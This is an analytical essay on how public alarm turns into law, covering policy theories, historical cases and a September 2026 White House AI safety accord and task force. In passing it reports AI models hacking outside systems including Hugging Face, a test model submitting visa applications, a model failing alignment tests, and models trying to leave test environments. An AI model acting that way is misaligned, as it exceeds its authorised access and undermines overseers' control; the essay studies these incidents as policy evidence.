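Worry about AI is widespread in the United States but not firmly held, and few people base their vote on it. Political scientists have long studied when such worry leads to laws, mostly in cases of pollution, accidents and nuclear power. Five of their theories are useful here because each predicts how soon a government will act after a scare and what the resulting law will contain.

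### Five accounts of alarm and policy

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argues that public interest in a problem usually passes through five stages. At first only experts worry. Next, a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that the problem can be fixed soon. They gradually learn what a fix would cost, and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem, as drivers do from the cars that make smog. Then they become discouraged or bored. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, though usually more than it had at the start.

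On this account, a legislature has to act before the public loses interest. But Downs thought that agencies and programmes created at the peak of interest almost always outlast that interest. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in 1964 for its War on Poverty. It was still running in 1972, with less money. The office was gone by 1975, but some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, still exist.

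Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noticed that Downs did not specify whether people learn the cost before or after the law passes. The bill may die if they learn it before, but after passage there is already an agency with staff, a budget and clients who will defend it.

John Kingdon developed his theory of policy windows in a 1984 book, after studying American health and transport policy. He saw problems, proposals and politics as three separate "streams", which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as flowing through the political system at the same time. When the three come together, they open a policy window, a short period in which a previously stuck proposal can pass. Successful advocates prepare their proposals before the window opens and, as Kingdon put it, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions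 at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

Kingdon's theory therefore predicts quick action if a finished proposal exists and probably none if it doesn't. It also predicts that the law will have been drafted before the scare and may fit it badly. A policy window can close because the crisis passes, a key official leaves or people think the problem is fixed, according to a summary in Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*. It can also close because nobody can agree on a single proposal.

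Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, widely noticed events that draw public and official attention to a problem. His stricter definition, quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues' *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, adds that the event is fairly rare, that it causes or suggests harm to a definable place or group, and that officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Critics can use such an event to argue that the harm would not have happened "if only" someone had acted.

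*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed the dominant issues on the agenda, and that interest groups often tried to widen the debate or contain it. Birkland's account therefore predicts quick attention, but law only where a group is ready to push for it. An AGI announcement fits the definition of a focusing event poorly, because any harm is in the future and falls on nobody in particular, while the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits it much better.

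In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the outline for a book, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991) proposed following eight American issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, across the twentieth century. They argued that policy barely changes for long periods, then shifts in short bursts whose effects can last for decades. In a later chapter, *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they compare the quiet periods to a thermostat, because pressure from one group provokes pressure from its opponents and little changes. In a burst, each change makes the next more likely. For example, when politicians respond to public worry by talking about an issue, the public worries more.

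This theory predicts that most scares will produce no new law and a few will produce a great deal, with little relation to the size of the event. The content of the law depends on how people see the issue and which institution takes it over. Bursts of enthusiasm matter as much as fear. While the public was excited about cheap atomic power, the nuclear industry and friendly officials built arrangements that protected the industry for years.

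The last account is the most pessimistic. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argue that repeating a fear can therefore make it seem more likely, which leads more people to repeat it. Some people repeat it because they assume others know more than they do, and some because disagreeing would make them unpopular. Activists, companies and officials who understand this can start such a cascade on purpose.

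A simple model shows how sensible people can end up wrong. Suppose a product is safe, and each person has a private hint about it that is right 60% of the time. People give their opinions in turn. If the first two both have wrong hints, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), they both raise the alarm. The third person has heard two alarms and has at most one reassuring hint, so they raise the alarm too, as does everyone after them. If the first two both have correct hints (36%), everyone agrees that the product is safe. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the process restarts with the next pair. The group therefore settles on a false alarm 31% of the time (16 / (16 + 36)), although a secret ballot of a thousand such people would almost certainly be right.

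Kuran and Sunstein expect laws produced this way to pass quickly, address minor risks, and do lasting harm. They also accept that such campaigns often do good by overcoming "public torpor" about a neglected problem.

### How long governments took

The table shows the number of days from each event to an official act. For statutes, the end date is the day the president signed the law, except in Germany, where it is the day the lower house voted.

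| Event | Official act | Days | Text ready before the event? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Space Act, 29 July 1958 | 298 | No, but there was an agency to build on | Yes |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | National Defense Education Act, 2 September 1958 | 333 | Partly | Its student loans continued until 2017 |
| US news of thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | Drug amendments, 10 October 1962 | 87 | Mostly | Yes |
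| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Law on emergency plans, 30 June 1980 | 460 | Partly, as guidance | Yes, through a matching regulation |
| Dolly the sheep, 23 February 1997 | Ban on federal funding of human cloning, 4 March 1997 | 9 | Partly | Yes, but no statute followed |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 | Partly | Mostly |
| Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | Nuclear exit law, 30 June 2011 | 111 | Mostly, in a law of 2002 | Yes |
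| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | US executive order on AI, 30 October 2023 | 334 | Partly | No; revoked after 448 days |

Leaders who can act alone are usually much faster than legislatures. President Clinton took nine days to ban federal funding of human cloning. Angela Merkel's government took four days to order Germany's oldest reactors to close for three months, and President Carter took two weeks to set up a commission on Three Mile Island. The six statutes took 45 to 460 days.

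The three fastest statutes all relied heavily on earlier proposals, as Kingdon's theory predicts. The clearest case is the response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much. By the summer of 1962 the bill was in trouble. Then the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide off the American market. The amended bill became law 87 days later.

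The best-known part of that law requires companies to prove that a new drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs, which is how Kelsey had stopped it. Other parts of the law did address the scandal. The manufacturer had sent the pills to more than a thousand American doctors as an "experimental" drug, so the law tightened control over drug trials and required patients' consent. Kefauver's measures to lower prices, the bill's original purpose, mostly disappeared.

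The count also depends on the starting date. The drug's maker withdrew it in West Germany in late November 1961, more than ten months before the American law. Officials and specialists knew about the danger well before the public did, and Congress acted only after the newspaper story.

The Patriot Act passed even faster. The Justice Department had wanted several of the act's surveillance powers in the 1990s, and Congress had refused some of them. The department had a draft within about a week of the September 11 attacks. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more limited bill, but House leaders replaced it with a broader text shortly before the vote. Most of the act is permanent, but two of its better-known surveillance powers, over business records and roving wiretaps, lapsed in March 2020 after Congress had renewed them several times.

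Germany first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, under a government of Social Democrats and Greens. In late 2010, Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of about 12 years. The Fukushima accident in Japan came three months later, 16 days before a state election in Baden-Württemberg. Merkel's party had governed the state for decades and lost it to a coalition led by the Greens. Parliament then passed a law that in effect restored the old policy, with fixed closing dates. The last three reactors shut down in April 2023, three and a half months late because of an energy crisis.

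Congress took most of a year to pass the Space Act and the National Defense Education Act after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, though the launch is often cited as a shock that moved Congress at once. About three months of the delay passed before Congress returned to session in January 1958. The Space Act created NASA out of an existing aviation research agency. The education act grew partly out of plans for federal scholarships that legislators and officials were working on before the launch, and its supporters added the word "defense" to win over colleagues who disliked federal spending on schools. The act also required students to swear that they did not support subversive organisations before they could get a loan. That requirement came from the fears of the time, and Congress repealed it in 1962.

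The slowest law in the table followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and dealt mainly with emergency planning. Three months before the accident, regulators had published non-binding guidance on planning zones around reactors. After the accident, this guidance became a condition for a licence. The accident was only partly responsible for ending the growth of American nuclear power. Congress had broken up the industry's main protector, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1974, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. This supports Baumgartner and Jones's argument that a strong industry can lose its political protection as people come to see it differently, a change that was well under way by the time of the accident in 1979.

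After the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was announced, the US government acted within days but then failed to pass a law. Clinton could issue his ban quickly partly because Congress had already stopped funding research that created human embryos. An advisory commission recommended a law against cloning a child, and almost nobody in Congress defended doing so. But some members wanted to ban all cloning of human embryos, while others wanted to protect medical research and ban only the birth of a cloned baby. The House passed the broader ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither version. Kingdon's theory explains this failure better than a theory about fear, because members who agreed on the danger could not agree on a bill.

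These cases give less support to the idea that a cascade of fear produces a law quickly. Kuran and Sunstein's leading example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste. The state declared a health emergency there on 2 August 1978, but President Carter did not sign the federal law on cleaning up such sites until 11 December 1980, 862 days later. A cascade may help to explain why that law passed, but the law took longer than every statute in the table.

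### The AI wave of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety.

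The White House had already called in the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, 155 days after ChatGPT's release. In July, seven companies promised to test their models and share information about risks. President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, and the summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there.

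Biden's executive order was slow for a measure that needed only one signature. Clinton's cloning ban was short and told agencies not to fund cloning, whereas Biden's order ran to more than 100 pages and gave tasks to dozens of agencies. Officials could draw on a federal guide to managing AI risk, published in January 2023, but they had no ready text for supervising frontier models, so they had to choose a compute threshold and find a legal basis for making developers report to the government.

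The order was also easy to remove. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The change of president is enough to explain the revocation, since the Republicans' 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order, though concern about extinction had also fallen in YouGov's polls by then. Congress held a series of forums on AI in the autumn of 2023 but passed no general law on frontier models afterwards.

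Other products of that year lasted longer. Britain announced a safety institute at the time of the summit, and the Commerce Department set up its own soon afterwards. Both now have new names and narrower stated purposes, but they remain the British and American bodies that test models. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations reappeared in California's SB 53, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. This is close to Downs's prediction that institutions and ideas from the peak would outlive the excitement, although the main American measure did not.

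The European Union had a draft AI law before the alarm over ChatGPT. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and member states agreed their position on it within a week of ChatGPT's release. That draft mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Parliament then added duties for the large models behind products like ChatGPT, which the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted. Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 610 days after ChatGPT's release. The alarm probably changed the law's content more than its speed, and may even have slowed it by giving negotiators a new and difficult issue to argue about.

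Fear is hard to separate from enthusiasm in these cases. The same product both frightened and impressed people, and ministers wanted the investment. The summit, the order and the European law might have looked much the same if officials had simply noticed that AI had become important.

### What larger samples show

A few famous cases can support almost any theory, so it helps to count a large number of them. Peters and Hogwood measured government activity by counting organisational changes. They recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and mid-1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area.

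Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Two-thirds of the changes in environmental bodies came in the 1970s, and 61% of those in defence came in the 1940s. The peaks came either when public concern was highest or just afterwards, which fits the idea that concern makes governments act. In five areas with enough data to compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood thought this supported Downs's claim that an issue never quite goes back to where it started.

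The 66% probably overstates the effect, because the periods are of unequal length. The "1930s" in the data last less than seven years, while the "1970s" last twelve and a half. In transport, which peaked in the 1960s, the rate fell from about 2.2 changes a year before the peak decade to 1.8 a year after it. The rate also fell in housing, which peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five areas. In defence the rate did rise, from 1.9 changes a year to 4.6, but the Cold War is a more obvious cause than lingering public attention. Activity can also peak because officials are undoing what their predecessors did.

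A study of American gun laws gives a sharper test because it starts from the events rather than the laws. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020) examined more than 20,000 firearm bills in state legislatures over about 25 years. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in that state introduced 15% more gun bills. A mass shooting led to about 66 times as many new bills per death as an ordinary gun murder, so legislators were responding mostly to the drama of the event.

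In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, a mass shooting raised the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions by 75%, but it had no significant effect on laws passed where Democrats were in control. Mass shootings reliably led to more proposals, but whether any became law, and whether those laws tightened or loosened restrictions, depended on who held power and what they already wanted. A frightening event involving AI could likewise help people who want to restrict frontier models or people who want to build them faster than China.

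### Scares that produced no law

The cases in the table are a seriously biased sample. Historians remember them because a law or an official order followed, and have much less reason to write about scares that led to neither. Anyone who starts from a law and looks back for an alarm will nearly always find one.

Suppose 10 of 100 scares lead to a law within a year, compared with 4 of 100 similar issues without a scare. Fear would then make a law two and a half times as likely, which is a large effect, but 90 of the 100 scares would still lead to no law within the year. Someone who studied only the 10 laws that followed scares would see alarm followed by action every time, and couldn't learn how much fear raises the odds of a law or how often a scare leads to none.

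The Sandy Hook shooting is a well-documented case in which fear did not produce a federal law. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at the elementary school in Connecticut. A bipartisan proposal to require background checks for more gun sales got 54 votes in the Senate on 17 April 2013, 124 days after the shooting, but needed 60. Support for universal background checks has exceeded 90% in some polls, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, but public interest generally fades within a month of a mass shooting. Congress did pass a narrower gun law in June 2022, 32 days after a shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A theory in which fear produces law would have to explain why the many mass shootings in between led to nothing comparable.

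Another failure more closely resembles an AGI announcement. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-replicating machines too small to see, along with genetic engineering and robotics, could wipe out humanity. He proposed giving up some kinds of research. Joy was a respected insider, and his warning caused wide discussion, including about "grey goo", the idea that such machines might consume everything on Earth. Congress responded to nanotechnology with a December 2003 law that banned nothing and funded more research, along with studies of the social and ethical questions.

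When Joy gave his warning, there were no victims, there had been no accident, and no organised group was promoting a bill. He was also writing about machines that did not yet exist, whereas today's frontier models do. His case is therefore a better guide to how governments would respond to a bare claim of AGI than to a demonstrated ability to break into networks.

Scandals about personal data are a third example. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress within a month, but by the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a general privacy law. Committees had several drafts, but members disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue, and another scandal would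 not have settled either question.

### Whether fear makes worse law

Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case that fear speeds up law. His *Probability Neglect* (2002) argues that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the risk was a painful electric shock, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

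If $10 is a fair price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about 70 times that. A legislature that followed voters' preferences of this kind would spend nearly as much on an unlikely danger as on a likely one, and would have less left for less frightening risks. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein applied the argument to fear after the 2001 attacks, pointing out that people can worry far more about terrorism than about statistically larger risks in ordinary life.

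Germany's nuclear exit shows the harm that laws driven by fear can do. German reactors were as safe after the Fukushima accident as before it, and Germany does not get tsunamis like the one that caused it. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that fossil-fuel power stations, mainly coal, had replaced much of the lost nuclear output and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Supporters of the exit reply that the accident showed such disasters can happen even in a rich country with experienced engineers, and that the estimate leaves out the problem of storing nuclear waste. But neither point explains why Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants.

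Haste also caused a legal error. German courts later ruled that the first order to shut the Biblis nuclear plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing.

The opposing argument is that officials neglect risks too. Before September 2001, American airlines let passengers carry small knives on board, and cockpit doors were easy to force. Kefauver's bill had spent more than a year in Congress when the thalidomide story broke. In such cases, officials have made no sound judgement for alarm to distort. Sunstein accepts much of this. He wrote in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that the availability heuristic "can be the solution, not the problem", because people take precautions when a vivid case reminds them of a danger. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he grants that a rule of caution may draw attention to neglected problems, but objects that it cannot guide policy, because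 both action and inaction carry risks.

Sunstein's argument is strongest where the probability is known. Insurers can count plane crashes, so it is possible to show that a traveller who drives out of fear is making a mistake. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that match or exceed human ability. A legislator can't neglect a probability that no one has been able to calculate, but can still neglect the available evidence, for example by treating every AGI claim as equally credible. Anyone who accuses legislators of overreacting therefore needs an independent reason to think the risk is small.

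Kuran and Sunstein propose shielding civil servants from public pressure and giving people better information about risks. Baumgartner and Jones's history of nuclear power suggests that the shielding can be dangerous. The officials who supervised the industry in the 1950s and 1960s were well shielded, and many of them shared its interests. Outside pressure ended the arrangement. Shielding experts is a good idea if they are independent and looking at the right problem. Much of the expertise on AI is inside the companies, and government testers depend on those companies for access, so letting specialists decide everything in private would be risky.

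The thalidomide and terrorism laws suggest that it is more useful to judge a law passed in alarm by why its ideas had met resistance earlier. Both laws reused ideas that Congress had resisted, so having a text ready does not guarantee that it is good. The drug industry had fought Kefauver's bill because it threatened profits, while Congress had rejected some of the powers the Justice Department wanted because members thought they intruded too far on private life. Fear weakened both kinds of resistance, and legislators in a hurry had little time to consider which kind they were overriding.

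Even the drug law had drawbacks that its supporters had not expected. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half since 1962, and he found little evidence that the missing drugs would have been ineffective. His critics pointed out that the decline had begun before the law and also happened in countries without it. Economists could debate this because the law had lasted long enough to be studied, and Congress kept its central rule while adjusting the approval process. Biden's order lasted only 448 days, so there is much less to learn from it.

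## September 2026: from an AGI claim to a White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 26 days after Greg Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, President Trump and six technology companies signed an agreement on AI safety. The Patriot Act took longer to become law after the September 11 attacks. But the agreement is voluntary, and the panic that preceded it began when a researcher resigned five days after Astra's launch. The month is useful evidence about AGI announcements only if the effect of Brockman's claim can be separated from the effects of other events.

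### The resignation letter

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He had worked there for four months and gave up his equity to speak out, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Several researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger confirmed that he and others believed AI could kill everyone, and Samuel Marks thought it could happen within a few years.

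In an interview for WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), Coxon spoke of AI hacking critical infrastructure and building "extinction-level bioweapons". He was most afraid of AI making itself more intelligent. He was extrapolating from what current systems can do and how independently they act, so his letter was mainly evidence that people inside a leading laboratory were frightened. Officials could have known that since May 2023, when the heads of three laboratories signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

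The letter had a much larger effect than its new information would explain. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, wrote that warnings from current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had dominated the world's news for a week. Until then, politicians discussing AI rules had mostly talked about data centres, jobs, education and civil liberties.

### Three days in Congress

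By Friday 11 September, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans, including Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who wanted a special session on AI. Their proposals ranged from a mandatory off switch to a ban on superintelligence. Solender described them as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary committee that would deal only with AI. Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested the same to the Democratic leaders of the House. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work away from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, had not decided whether to pursue it if his party won the majority.

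Not all Democrats were alarmed. One senior committee member, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee, because it would spare other committees' staff having to learn about AI.

Congressional leaders showed no such urgency. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the House planned to sit for only four more days before the election on 3 November. Speaker Mike Johnson had scheduled a narrow bill on data centres for one of those days and gave no sign of planning anything broader. Congress had several competing ideas and a six-week recess ahead. It lacked the ready draft and willing leaders that had helped the Patriot Act pass quickly in 2001. Many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027.

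Similarly, legislators reliably introduce more bills after mass shootings but pass them only if the people in power already want them.

### Calls to slow down

The companies' leaders responded within days. In an interview on 11 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he favoured an industry-wide slowdown in AI development and hinted that companies were already discussing one. He also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, partly because of safety concerns about the latest models.

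Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay on the need to "pace the frontier". He wanted the leading laboratories in democratic countries to slow down or pause together, and warned that some of this would need an exemption from antitrust law. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel. He also promised that outside evaluators would work permanently in Anthropic's offices, and said he preferred the non-profit METR for the role.

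Trump rejected a slowdown. WPLG reported that he largely dismissed the concerns and said the United States must not fall behind China. Kahn described him as lashing out at Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation.

The fears became harder to dismiss in the weeks before the accord, as several AI companies disclosed or faced reports of security incidents involving their own models. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI deserves some credit for holding it back, since no law required it to. The decision also showed that the successor to what OpenAI had called the world's most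 aligned model could be less aligned.

### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the government's main response to that month's alarm, is one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Brockman, who had made the AGI claim, signed for OpenAI. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

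Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although both joined the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
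2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

This is similar to how large companies check their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have internal financial controls and an independent audit committee. It also required most of them to have an outside auditor examine those controls. Unlike the accord, the act created a public body to inspect the auditors and set penalties, including prison for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

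It does address a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is right, a board committee that hears directly from safety staff and outside auditors might have acted on those warnings. But OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and the company's models still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A committee helps only if the warnings reach it and it is willing to overrule the executives.

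None of the four layers involves the government. Suppose an outside auditor found that a company's monitoring had missed half of its models' attempts to leave a test environment. The auditor would report this to the board committee, which would have to make sure the company fixed the problem. The four layers would not require anyone to tell a public official, publish the finding or delay a release.

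### How voluntary it is

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It acknowledges that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but sets no date or condition for doing so. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

People who wanted different things could all approve of that text. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu thought Sacks treated the matter as settled.

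Opinions differed more sharply outside the companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies could still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute about a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies, which seems to be either the accord or a companion to it. He considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

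Wheeler's objection is serious because a company that writes modest controls for itself can pass an honest audit of them. The regular meetings could produce a stricter common standard, but the companies would still be writing the standard they have to meet.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, and other administration officials are counting on more than moral obligation. They believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival ordinary government oversight. Roughly, the argument is that a company may be committing fraud if it tells investors its safety controls are sound after its own auditor has told the board otherwise. Written audit reports would give investors and prosecutors the evidence.

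That threat is real for a company that sells shares, and Anthropic was preparing to do so. But securities law protects investors from being misled about a risk. A company could still warn in its prospectus that its technology might be catastrophic, as Anthropic's leaked draft did, and then expose the public to that risk.

Other existing laws could make the promises partly enforceable. If a company copied the four layers into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for ignoring them. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deceptive. Both routes depend on what a company publishes about its safety practices, so a company that signed the accord would face the least legal risk by publishing very little.

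### A new name for AI

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, separate from the accord, that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order covers federal documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

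*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) warns readers that "super intelligence" in the accord simply means AI. In an emergency, an official who reads about a "super intelligence incident" might not know whether a chatbot has leaked data or something much worse has happened. The term also makes it harder for a government to say plainly that a company has built something new, because it already covers every chatbot.

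Of that day's two documents, only the order was legally binding, and it applied to federal agencies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Kupor, and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, described Clayton and Ferguson as its heads.

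Clayton's background fits the accord's approach, since he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020.

The members disagree about regulation. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had quietly encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. By early October these reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Michael and Sacks were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. Part of Clayton's job is to get these camps to agree on a policy, and Trump has instructed him that nothing should hold up innovation.

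Kupor defended the lack of legislation by arguing that a fixed set of rules would assume a fixed state of knowledge and have unintended consequences. He is right about some rules, such as compute thresholds. The argument is weaker against a duty to report when a model breaks into someone else's computers, because that duty would make sense however the models were trained.

The task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The report will assess three risk areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s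 AI task force gets to work*). AGI is not among the three, so the officials, like the testing institutes, chose to study particular dangers instead of the label.

The task force also plans to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Kupor wanted to hear first from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. He suggested that one outcome might be dividing AI regulation among existing agencies.

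### A system for reporting incidents

Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. The reporting system would fill the accord's most obvious gap, because a government cannot respond to an incident if only the company's directors know about it.

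The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then told all AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated". They did not discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that did not report an incident. Still, these officials' requests carry more weight than their legal status suggests, because Ferguson's agency can demand documents and the companies remembered the export order that had switched off two Anthropic models in June.

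Threats may not be the best way to get honest reports. Since 1976, American pilots have reported near misses to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, because regulators had learned that pilots would not readily admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The AI reporting system would ask companies to admit theirs to a Pentagon official. After its court fight with the Pentagon over the supply-chain label, Anthropic might reasonably wonder how the department would use its reports.

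However, there are far fewer AI companies than pilots, their incidents can harm outsiders, and some companies have kept incidents from the public. A system with no penalty might collect only reports that companies were willing to publish anyway. A reasonable compromise would protect companies that report promptly and punish those that hide incidents, but the punishment would probably require a law.

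### What moved officials

Brockman's claim came first, but there is very little sign that it caused the events that followed. The members of Congress whom Solender quoted were talking about the warning from Anthropic's staff. Five days had passed since the launch without a comparable reaction. The accord doesn't mention AGI in any of its four layers, and nothing in it depends on how general a model is. The closest parallel is the White House's announcement of an "Era of Super Intelligence" less than four weeks after Brockman's "AGI era". Trump may have liked the phrase, but similar wording is poor evidence that the claim changed a policy.

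The claim could have had an indirect effect. Astra's launch put powerful AI in the news, and its "critical" cyber rating gave people a concrete reason to worry. That may have made more people ready to believe Coxon the following week, but there is no way to test this.

Coxon's letter is the best explanation for the reaction in Congress. Dozens of members spoke out within three days of it, many in direct response. But it can't be the whole explanation, because more famous people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Altman, had given similar warnings of grave danger for years with less effect. Bill Joy's warning in 2000 led to no restrictions.

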